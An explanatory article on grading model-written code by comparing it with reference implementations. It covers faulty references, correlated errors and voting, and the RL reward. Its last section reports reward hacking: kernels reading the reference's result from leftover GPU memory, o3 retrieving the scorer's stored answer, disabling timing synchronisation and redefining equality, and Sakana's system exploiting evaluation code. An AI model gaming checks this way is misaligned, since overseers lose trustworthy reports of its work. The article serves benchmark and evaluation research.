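# How checking generated code against a reference implementation goes wrong

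## What differential checking assumes

Differential checking grades a program by comparing its outputs with those of a reference, a second program that already does the same job. Both programs receive the same inputs, and a rule called the comparator decides whether their outputs count as the same. The reference may be a model solution to a programming exercise, or an old C program that somebody wants to replace with a Rust translation. An input on which the comparator finds the outputs different is called a divergence, and one divergence is normally enough to fail the program under test.

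Differential checking suits code that language models write, because there is a lot of it and its form is hard to predict. Comparing the text of this code with a reference solution would tell a grader little, because two pieces of code can look nothing alike and still mean the same thing, as Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. Running the code avoids this problem. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend execution as the main training signal both for writing code from a description and for translating it between languages, wherever tests can check the code's behaviour.

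In reinforcement learning the verdict becomes a payment. The model reads a task and writes several programs for it. A script runs each program on a fixed set of inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and pays 1 if they all match and 0 if any does not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the programs that earned more than the others become more probable and the rest less so. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, give the standard reward for a program $C$ and a test suite $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs $I_j$ with expected outputs $O_j$:

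$$R(C,\mathcal{T}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } (I_j, O_j) \in \mathcal{T},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j)$ is the output of $C$ on $I_j$. Xu and colleagues say the reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and the expected outputs can be trusted.

Those expected outputs usually come from a reference, even when no reference runs during training. The pipeline in *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) runs existing solution programs on machine-made inputs and stores the outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Training then needs only the stored outputs, so the dependence on a reference is easy to miss. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of methods for writing tests with language models, describes a training set-up that uses trusted unit tests but no reference code, and warns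 against calling such a set-up free of reference supervision.

### From compilers to rewards

Testers have long had trouble knowing what the right answer is. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 for a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, reports that researchers had made much less progress on oracles than on generating inputs. For programs written to compute answers nobody knows, Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981. Another team writes the program again, perhaps in another language, and testers check whether the two versions agree. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems extended this idea by running several versions in parallel and settling disagreements by vote.

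*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how comparing programs' results became routine at the computer maker Digital. McKeeman's group generated random C programs, fed each one to several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found new compiler bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers, which served as the reference.

McKeeman treated a difference between compilers as only a possible bug, because the C standard leaves many choices to the compiler and two compilers can disagree while both are right. When a test produced a difference, the group's system ran it again with checks around each arithmetic operation, and discarded it if the test program had broken the rules of C. The test programs printed only a few significant digits of floating-point numbers, to hide rounding differences. If a comparison compiler crashed, the system dropped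 the test. A person then reviewed the remaining differences before reporting any.

Liu and colleagues applied differential checking to model-written code with EvalPlus, a framework for testing solutions to programming benchmarks. They used it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. EvalPlus generated more inputs, up to an average of 764.1 per task, and compared each model's program with a reference on all of them. This was evaluation, where someone can still look into the failures behind a surprising score. In training, the comparison sets the reward immediately, many thousands of times. Differences that McKeeman treated as leads to investigate now decide whether a program is judged correct, without anyone reading them.

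### The formal picture

Let the specification $S$ be the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ is an input the task permits and $y$ is an acceptable output for it. Let $S(x)$ be the set of acceptable outputs for $x$, which may have one member or many. A generated program $g$ is correct if $g(x) \in S(x)$ for every permitted $x$.

$S$ is an ideal. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, distinguish it from any written requirements, which may themselves be mistaken. A grader has to work with substitutes: the reference $r$, the comparator $\sim$, and a finite set $T$ of tested inputs. Differential checking accepts $g$ exactly when

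$$g(x) \sim r(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

Differential checking tests whether generated code matches the reference implementation, not whether it meets the specification. Every wrong verdict comes from a difference between these two conditions. The check can fail a correct program, which is a false rejection, or pass a wrong one, which is a false acceptance.

Staats and colleagues have names for oracles that avoid these errors on a given test. An oracle is complete if it passes every program that behaves correctly on the test, and sound if every program it passes did behave correctly. They add that oracles in practice are rarely sound, for example because many observe only some of a program's outputs. (The vocabulary is not stable. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses "sound" of tests in relation to the reference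 solution, and a test can agree perfectly with a reference that is wrong about the task.)

Six assumptions stand behind the use of the verdict as a judgment of correctness:

1. The reference is correct: $r(x) \in S(x)$ for every $x$ in $T$.
2. The reference and the generated program are independent, so that a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely.
3. $T$ contains only inputs that the task permits.
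4. Each input has one acceptable output, up to the comparator: if $y$ and $y'$ are both in $S(x)$, then $y \sim y'$.
5. Both programs repeat their outputs when they run again on the same input.
6. The comparator separates right from wrong: if $y$ is in $S(x)$ and $y'$ is not, then $y \sim y'$ is false.

If the five assumptions other than independence hold, the check accepts $g$ if and only if $g$ is correct on all of $T$. For any $x$ in $T$, the reference output $r(x)$ is acceptable. If $g(x)$ is also acceptable, both outputs belong to $S(x)$, and the comparator passes $g$ on $x$ because acceptable outputs match one another. If $g(x)$ is unacceptable, the comparator reports a divergence because it distinguishes acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

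That argument does not assume that the reference and the generated program are independent. If the reference is known to be right, it does not matter whether both have the same author. But graders seldom know that the reference is right. They infer it from other programs' agreement with it, and that agreement is evidence only to the extent that the programs are independent.

### One small function

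HumanEval task 58 is to write a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the only correct output is [2, 3].

Suppose a bug in the reference leaves duplicates in its output, so that it returns [2, 2] for the lists [2, 2] and [2]. A correct program returns [2] and fails the check, which is a false rejection. A program with the same bug returns [2, 2] and passes, which is a false acceptance. When the check is used as a reward, it rewards the model for repeating the bug.

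How often the second error happens depends on where the two programs came from. If the reference's author and the model make unrelated mistakes, a faulty reference will mostly cause divergences, and many failures on one task give someone a reason to check the reference. If they make the same mistake, the outputs agree and nothing prompts a check. Xu and colleagues measured something close to this while training without any reference. They scored each program by how often its output agreed with the majority of programs from the same model. Programs that matched the majority on every input still failed the hidden tests 44.2% of the time for the smaller of their two models and 51.9% for the larger. These failures may not all be shared errors, since the inputs may have missed the case that mattered, but they show that unanimous agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

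Benchmark builders sometimes knowingly accept the risk. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had the language model GPT-4 write new tasks and their references. They compared two GPT-4 solutions to find unclear task descriptions, then checked every problem and reference by hand. The hand check matters because one model can misread a task the same way in both solutions.

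Now suppose the reference is correct but $T$ contains an invalid input, with None in place of the first list. The reference crashes, while the generated program treats None as an empty list and returns an empty list. The outputs differ, but the task specifies two lists as input, so neither behavior is wrong and the rejection is false. Liu and colleagues guard against this with input contracts, which are assertions in the code that filter out inputs the task does not permit. They wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks.

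The wording of the task can also make the check's verdict wrong. ChatGPT's solution to task 58 sorts the common elements but then, in its last line, converts them to a Python set, which does not keep the order. On the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], the standard Python interpreter returns [8, 1, 6], where the reference returns [1, 6, 8]. The check correctly rejects the program. Without the word "sorted", the task would read "return the common elements of two lists, without duplicates", and the same program would be correct. The check would wrongly reject it, even with the same reference and comparator, because the task would then have several acceptable outputs and exact comparison accepts only the one that the reference happened to produce. *LLM-Based Test Generation* states that passing against a reference is evidence only if the reference meets the requirement and the test ignores incidental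 behaviour.

The natural fix is a looser comparator. *HARDTESTGEN* has a language model write a judging function for tasks that need one, such as those where the answer is a set and order does not matter. Comparing the two outputs as sets would correctly accept ChatGPT's program under the relaxed wording. Under the original wording, it would wrongly accept the same program's unsorted output, and under either wording it would treat [2, 2, 3] as equal to [2, 3], although the task forbids duplicates. But a comparator can also be too strict, like the oracle Staats and colleagues describe, which expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where that accuracy is adequate.

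The last assumption is that a program returns the same output every time it runs. This can fail if the lists hold words instead of numbers, because Python by default randomizes the order of a set of strings each time the interpreter starts. ChatGPT's program can then return the same words in different orders on different runs. Exact comparison with a sorted reference will pass it on some runs and fail it on others, so the model may receive both 1 and 0 for the same code. The failures are false rejections if the task allows any order. If the task requires sorted output, the program is wrong and the passes are false acceptances.

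### Wrong references and missing inputs

False acceptances have two origins. In the cases above, the generated program gave a wrong answer on an input in $T$, and the check let it pass because the reference was also wrong or the comparator was too loose. In the other kind, the program answers every tested input correctly but fails on an untested one. HumanEval's original tests for task 58 accepted a faulty program from ChatGPT in this way. Python iterates over small sets of small integers in order of their remainder on division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 look sorted, and only a common element of 8 or more is likely to expose the error. In the original tests, the common elements always happened to come out in ascending order.

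Much of the work on rewards for code is about inputs that the tests miss. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their enlarged test suites, its share of solved HumanEval tasks fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds training sets with about 200 varied tests per problem and reports significantly fewer false acceptances than with the original set, which had about 100 tests per problem, many of them alike. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), in *ScenEval*, point out a problem that adding more tests does not solve by itself. Tests that a tool derives from the reference's code explore only what the reference does, so they cannot reveal something extra in the generated program, such as malicious code. They propose deriving a second set of tests from the generated program and running those on the reference too. However,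 some of the extra behaviour may involve inputs that the task does not cover, and a disagreement on those inputs does not prove a fault.

The discussion from here on concerns the reference and the comparison, and covers missing inputs only where a verdict makes no sense without them. Adding tests does not fix a faulty reference. The check requires agreement on every input in $T$, so adding an input can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. More tests therefore catch more wrong programs, but they cannot make the check accept a correct program it has already rejected. They also give a faulty reference more chances to cause the rejection of a correct program. If the reference is wrong on a single input out of 764, every program that gets that input right fails the check. Liu and colleagues had to reimplement HumanEval's references, some of which turned out to be wrong, before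 they could rely on their larger test suites.

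## Incorrect reference solutions

A reference solution is defective if, on some input the task permits, it gives an unacceptable output or takes too long to give any. Liu and colleagues reimplemented HumanEval's reference solutions and compared each new one with the original. The disagreements led them to 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten references had faulty logic and computed something other than what the task describes. Five failed on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

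The reference solution to HumanEval's problem 76 misses an edge case. The task is to decide whether a number x is a whole-number power of n. The reference starts from 1 and keeps multiplying by n until the product reaches x. With x = 5 and n = 0, the product falls to 0 and stays there, so the program never finishes, although the right answer is "no". Whoever wrote the task may not have meant to allow n = 0, but the description does not exclude it, and only an input contract would settle whether it is allowed.

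A slow reference distorts results when the grader measures time. If the time limit is a multiple of the reference's running time, a slow reference loosens the limit and lets inefficient programs pass. If the score is speed relative to the reference, ordinary code looks fast. HumanEval's reference for listing the primes below n (problem 96) tests each prime by trying every smaller number from 2 up as a divisor. It is correct, but a program that stops at the square root will be much faster. Builders of efficiency benchmarks often supply better baselines. According to *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of efficient data-science code, the ENAMEL benchmark takes 142 tasks from HumanEval and measures programs against an expert-designed solution for each. DSEffi-Bench takes its own tasks from Stack Overflow questions, and only about 17.5% of its references faithfully follow the accepted answer.

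### A date checker that rejects 31 December

HumanEval problem 124 asks for a function, `valid_date`, that returns True if a string such as 12-31-1999 is a valid date, with the month first, and False if it is not. The reference returns False when this condition holds:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

The programmer wanted to reject days below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python applies "and" before "or", so the condition means "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". The second half doesn't depend on the month, so the function rejects the 31st of every month. Brackets around the two day tests would fix it. Liu and colleagues exposed the error with the generated input 12-31-1999.

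The line for the seven 31-day months lacks the same brackets, but there the mistake is harmless because no month has more than 31 days. The February line has the same form with a limit of 29, so the function also rejects the 30th of every month that has one. The April line alone would make the reference wrong on 7 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, and the February line raises that to 18.

Suppose a grader draws $n$ valid dates at random and stores the reference's outputs as the expected ones. If the reference is wrong on a share $p$ of valid dates, the probability that at least one expected output is wrong is

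$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Random valid dates | April line alone ($p = 7/365$) | Full function ($p = 18/365$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

If a reference solution produces even one wrong expected output, every correct program fails the test suite. A grader usually builds the suite once and reuses it, so the chance that it contains such an error is also the chance that a model can't pass the task by solving it correctly.

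A correct program passes all of HumanEval's original tests, because none of them triggers the bug in the reference solution. People wrote these tests by hand, including the expected outputs, and the valid dates they use include 11 March 2000, 4 June 2020 and 1 January 2007. The faulty reference became a problem only when it supplied the expected outputs for a larger suite. If a reference is wrong on one input in a thousand, about 10% of suites with 100 random inputs will contain at least one wrong expected output, as will about 63% of suites with 1,000.

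### Later audits

Newer benchmarks have wrong references too, even some that were built carefully. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited their own Python benchmark. An author who had not written the tasks tried to break each reference and its tests. Among the first 138 tasks, 7 references failed or contradicted their own tests, and 5 had a reproducible security flaw. Faults in the tests were more common. In 28 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description did not state, and in 59, a wrong program could pass them.

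After the repairs, Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 stored programs and found that 170 verdicts changed. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so average correctness rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that individual verdicts are right, which matters in training because the model is rewarded based on each verdict.

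Finding a wrong reference solution in research-level science can require an expert. SciCode is a benchmark of research problems in mathematics and the natural sciences, each split into subproblems, and its tests compare a program's numerical output with stored answers. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists rework all 65 test problems, which revealed 263 defects. In 33 cases the stored answer was wrong, for instance because a rotation had the wrong sign. In another 9 the target was invalid or no method could reproduce it. Of the 263 defects, 192 led the tests to reject correct solutions, and recognising 150 of those took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

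The corrections raised the scores of twelve recent models from 45–60% of subproblems to 84–98%. For whole problems, which count as solved only if every subproblem passes, the range rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Wrong answers in the references explain only part of the increase. The largest group of defects, with 77 cases, was tasks failing to state a convention, which the corrected tasks do state.

Some benchmarks that do not ask for code also depend on reference programs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases and a program computes the reference answers. In the tax section of one of them, RuleArena, the instructions say that a certain amount cannot fall below zero, but the program does not apply this limit. Adding the limit changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

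Large collections of existing solutions need filtering before they can serve as references. Many programs in CodeNet, a large dataset of solutions to programming problems, are incorrect. *PROBE* (2026), a code benchmark that takes its references from CodeNet, first removed the solutions labelled incorrect, then those that failed CodeNet's tests, and finally those that failed a fuller test suite of its own.

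Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that about 46% had gone through no quality-assurance check. Manual review was the most common method, at 45.8%. Only 1.2% used code execution as a check, although running a reference against its own tests takes very little effort.

### Writing the solution again

Independent re-implementation, the method that exposed the error in `valid_date`, can find errors that nobody suspected. But it finds them only on inputs that somebody runs, and only if the second programmer has not made the same mistake, so the 18 defects found in HumanEval are a minimum. When the two versions disagree, a person still has to read the task to work out which one is wrong and whether the task permits the input.

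The EvalPlus versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, can also have faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded two of their 542 problems, HumanEval/32 and Mbpp/590, because the reference solutions failed their own hidden tests in the software that ran them. One task is to find a zero of a polynomial and the other is to convert polar coordinates, so the cause may be how the tests compare floating-point numbers rather than the solutions. Either way, a correct program could also fail these tests.

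*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits formal specifications written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and lists 81 flawed entries. When language models tried to prove that an implementation met the reference specification, each model noticed 39 to 44 of the flaws. Comparing the reference with a separately written specification exposed most of the 81. In a few cases, though, a model proved its own specification equivalent to a flawed reference. The two specifications shared a bug or a faulty helper function, or both were impossible to satisfy on some input.

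Writing a second version of scientific code requires redoing the science. Reviewers of SciCode rederived the target answer for each problem, and each defect they reported went through a second round of review aimed at refuting it. Few builders of training sets with thousands of tasks could do this much work.

### Running the reference on its own tests

Running the reference on its own tests takes much less work. This catches plain contradictions, like the 7 in CodeAssay, but only if the expected outputs come from somewhere else. If the reference produced them, it will pass even when it is wrong. In OpenExempt, a benchmark on legal exemptions, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found a final allocation of $8,200 where an intermediate step had given a maximum of $4,450. Rerunning the benchmark's own valuation code reproduced the published values, including the inconsistent ones.

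Tests from an independent source help only to the extent that they reject incorrect code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately incorrect fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. In 14 of the tasks, at least one incorrect fix passed all the tests. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The reference solution passed in all 19 that ran, but in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, an incorrect fix passed too. An incorrect reference solution might well have passed in those 4 tasks.

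Rajan then tried to strengthen 11 weak SWE-bench tasks with new tests written by a language model. The reference in SWE-bench is the gold patch, the project developers' own fix for the problem. Rajan ran each new test on the gold patch before using it, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed.

Each of these failures means that the test or the gold patch is wrong, and the count does not separate the two. The best evidence about which is wrong comes from an earlier run without this check, in which another language model judged whether the new tests would catch the incorrect fixes. Rajan executed 8 of the tests that the model had approved. Six failed on the gold patch, and in all six the test was at fault. One of them expected a function to turn HTML codes into characters, when the function does the opposite. Of the other two tests, one worked as intended and the test runner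 could not load the other.

Most of the 65 were therefore probably bad tests as well, since developers had reviewed and used the gold patches, whereas nobody had ever run the new tests. But there were only six cases, and even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the gold patch being wrong in up to 39% of such failures.

Two of the six tests failed because of their own coding errors, a wrong import and a repeated argument, so those failures are no evidence of whether the gold patch is correct. The other four expected different behaviour from what the gold patch produced. Someone has to check the documentation or the original bug report to tell whether the test or the patch is wrong, because a correct test would also fail on a faulty patch.

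Rajan's procedure does not make this distinction. It discards every test that fails on the gold patch and has the model generate another. Paul and colleagues do much the same in ScenEval, deleting any generated test that the reference fails. This is a sensible way to remove broken tests, but it also removes any test that exposes a real bug in the reference. The reference then passes every remaining test by construction, so its perfect score is not evidence that it is correct. Having a person read the discarded tests that ran properly would take little effort and might catch some faulty references.

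### Suspecting the problems that models fail

Model scores can also help find bad tasks, because a problem that strong models keep failing is either very hard or faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%), which is 16% of the full benchmark even if the other 362 problems are all sound. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required particular implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

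These faults are mostly in the tests and descriptions rather than the gold patches. But a wrong reference produces the same symptom when it supplies the expected outputs, so the same search should find it. The search also saves labour because reviewers read only the problems that models fail. It does raise some false alarms. In the first audit, about two in five of the problems had no material fault.

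Searching for problems that every model fails misses defects that reject only some correct solutions. In SciCode, 155 of the 287 scored subproblems had a defect that could reject a correct solution, which leaves 132 without one. Kimi K3, the model with the highest subproblem score on the original version, passed 60.3%, or about 173, so it must have passed at least 41 of the defective subproblems, all of which the search would miss. It may have passed them because it happened to choose the sign or starting index that the stored answer assumed.

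It also overlooks a wrong reference whose mistake the models share, because the high pass rate makes the problem look easy.

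## Whether the reference and the generated code are independent

Agreement between generated code and a reference is evidence that the code is correct only if the two could have disagreed. They may agree on an input because both make the same mistake or, even if the reference is correct, because the generated code obtains the reference's output and returns it instead of solving the task. Testing more inputs will not reveal either problem.

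### References chosen by agreement

Builders of large datasets have thousands of problems, often without a solution they fully trust. Asking a language model to write the expected outputs works badly. In a case study in *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano wrote complete unit tests from task descriptions. Across six benchmarks, reviewers traced 80% to 91% of the faulty tests to a wrong expected output and the rest to a bad input. Builders therefore usually get the outputs by running programs and use agreement between programs to decide which outputs to believe.

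*HARDTESTGEN* compares human-written programs and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. It runs up to eight programs per problem, preferring reliable sources such as accepted submissions from the contest site AtCoder. This rule is weaker than a majority vote because eight programs form 28 pairs, and one agreeing pair is enough even if the other six programs produce different outputs.

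The 90% threshold also lets a faulty program pair with a correct one. HumanEval's faulty `valid_date` function, for example, agrees with a correct version on about 95% of random valid dates. If the pipeline keeps only the outputs on which the two agree, every stored output is correct, but the suite omits the dates that expose the bug, so a generated program with the same bug passes. If both programs in the pair have the bug, they agree on every date, and the wrong outputs go into the suite.

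The pipeline started from 32,500 problems, each with at least one human solution that was supposed to be correct. For 6.62% of the problems, all of these solutions turned out to be wrong, and for another 5.85% the agreement rule left no outputs. These figures include only the failures that the pipeline caught. It would have counted two programs with the same mistake as a success.

The finished tests still agree fairly well with the contest sites' verdicts. Averaged over four levels of difficulty, they accepted 96.5% of the correct programs that GPT-4o wrote and 91.7% of those from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Wrong expected outputs can explain only part of the false rejections, because some correct programs were rejected when they exceeded the time limits.

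A model can write the reference when no human solution exists. *ALGO* (2023) uses a language model to write a reference solution for checking more efficient programs. An appendix to *HARDTESTGEN* applies the idea with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes a slow program that tries every possibility. One problem asks whether two rows of letters and wildcards can be rearranged to match. Claude could not solve it directly, but it wrote a program that tried all seven permitted letters for each wildcard and gave the right output on every test. The test inputs had to be small because the running time grows so fast that the program is useless beyond about ten characters.

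On 165 AtCoder problems, tests made in this way rejected 2.2% of correct programs and accepted 17.7% of wrong ones. AceCoder, a rival method, has the model write inputs and outputs together, then discards any test that a stronger model's solution fails. Its tests rejected 2.6% of correct programs and accepted 32.5% of wrong ones. The stronger model's solution is in effect AceCoder's reference, so a wrong test survives if both models made the same error.

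Besides being simple, exhaustive search has little in common with the efficient algorithm that the task calls for, so a mistake in the clever step of a generated program is unlikely to appear in the reference too, though a misreading of the task can still appear in both.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a builder takes the majority output of three references. Each is wrong on 5% of inputs, and when two are wrong on the same input they give the same wrong output. (For yes-or-no tasks they always do. Where wrong outputs differ, there may be no majority, and the builder can drop the input.) If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two references fail or all three do:

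$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7% of inputs. If every error has a single shared cause, all three fail together and the majority is wrong on 5% of inputs, no better than one reference alone. The table adds an intermediate case, in which half of each program's errors come from a cause common to all of them and the rest are independent.

| Errors | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong |
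|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared cause | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All from a shared cause | 5% | 5% |

Adding references removes the independent errors quickly and leaves the shared ones untouched.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Say that every program handles 90% of inputs correctly, and that on the other 10% each program has an independent one-in-two chance of being wrong. Each program is again wrong on 5% of inputs. But on a hard input, at least two of three programs fail half the time, so the majority is wrong on 5% of inputs too, and the vote has gained nothing. In general, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on a random input with probability

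$$E[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x)),$$

which equals the $p^2$ of full independence only if all inputs are equally hard.

### People who never spoke to each other

In N-version programming, engineers run several versions of a program and take a vote on their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million random inputs alongside a reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference's.

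*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) summarises the result: the versions were individually very reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicts. Their follow-up traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in geometric calculations. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the experiment tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting can still help when failures are correlated, though less than the simple formula predicts.

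### Whether language models make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million inputs.

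Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of those 115 would involve one very faulty program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The excess was much larger within single languages. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

The main shared mistake was again geometric. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has radius 1, but the circle through all three has radius 5.05. With a limit of 2, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

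Changing the language or the agent system did little to separate the programs. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if sixteen of the programs share one identical set of failures and two others share another. Among pairs from different agent systems, 55% had identical failures, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. (Some of the other failures are debatable. The specification does not settle how to measure an angle in two of the conditions, and a program could fail there by choosing a different method from the reference.)

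Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. In 68% of the groups, the majority was never wrong. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs per million, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. If one of these groups supplied the expected outputs for 1,000 random inputs, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one was wrong.

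Results from one specification with a notorious geometric trap might be a special case. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models, five languages and 224 contest problems from PROBE. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. When each fails 3 tests out of 10, the expected overlap is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so two programs that fail the same 3 tests are 3 standard deviations above expectation.

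Over all pairs, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases such as maximum sizes. This measure treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from hard tests that most programs fail rather than from similarity between models. The distinction matters little when choosing a reference, because a majority is wrong on those tests either way.

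The choice of model had the largest effect. In simulations by Nogueira and colleagues, votes among five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would allow, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so sampling one model repeatedly with varied prompts does not produce independent references.

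The twelve models include several small or old ones, and none is close to the best models of late 2026. Stronger models in the study failed less often, and their failures overlapped less with those of other models, but samples from the same strong model still failed together. This is the worst case for a training reward, because a model trained against references from its own family is rewarded for the family's mistakes. References from people or unrelated models are safer, and an exhaustive-search program is safer still on small inputs.

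### Taking the reference's output

A generated program that shares no mistakes with the reference can still match it by copying its output. The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Kernel graders measure speed as well as correctness, so they tend to run the reference and the generated program side by side.

The benchmark KernelBench gives a model a reference written in PyTorch, a Python library for deep learning, and asks for a faster version in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) found a fault in its grading code when they used it for reinforcement learning. The grader ran the reference immediately before the generated code. PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory for reuse and does not clear it when a program asks for an uninitialised block, so the generated code could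 receive, for its output, the memory that still held the reference's result.

Suppose the output has 1,000 values and the kernel writes only the first 100. The other 900 are the reference's own values, so the whole output matches, whatever tolerance the comparator uses. The kernel also looks fast, because it has skipped most of the work. Baronio and colleagues score each kernel by

$$S = 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}},$$

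where the $T$s are running times and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a kernel that passes the comparison and 0 otherwise. A complete kernel that is as fast as the reference earns 1.3. The partial kernel, if it takes a tenth of the time, would earn 10.3 on the faulty grader. The model does not have to look for the fault, since an ordinary bug that leaves part of the output unwritten is enough to trigger it.

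Other programs are written to take the reference's answer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The scorer had already computed the correct answer for comparison. o3's code searched back through the chain of active function calls, found that answer in the scorer's memory and returned it instead of computing its own. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with its output returned true.

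METR found some kind of cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to return the stored answer was what the user intended, it answered "no" each time.

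Search without training can find the same kind of weakness. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce these speed-ups. The company then admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a report on Hackster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels.

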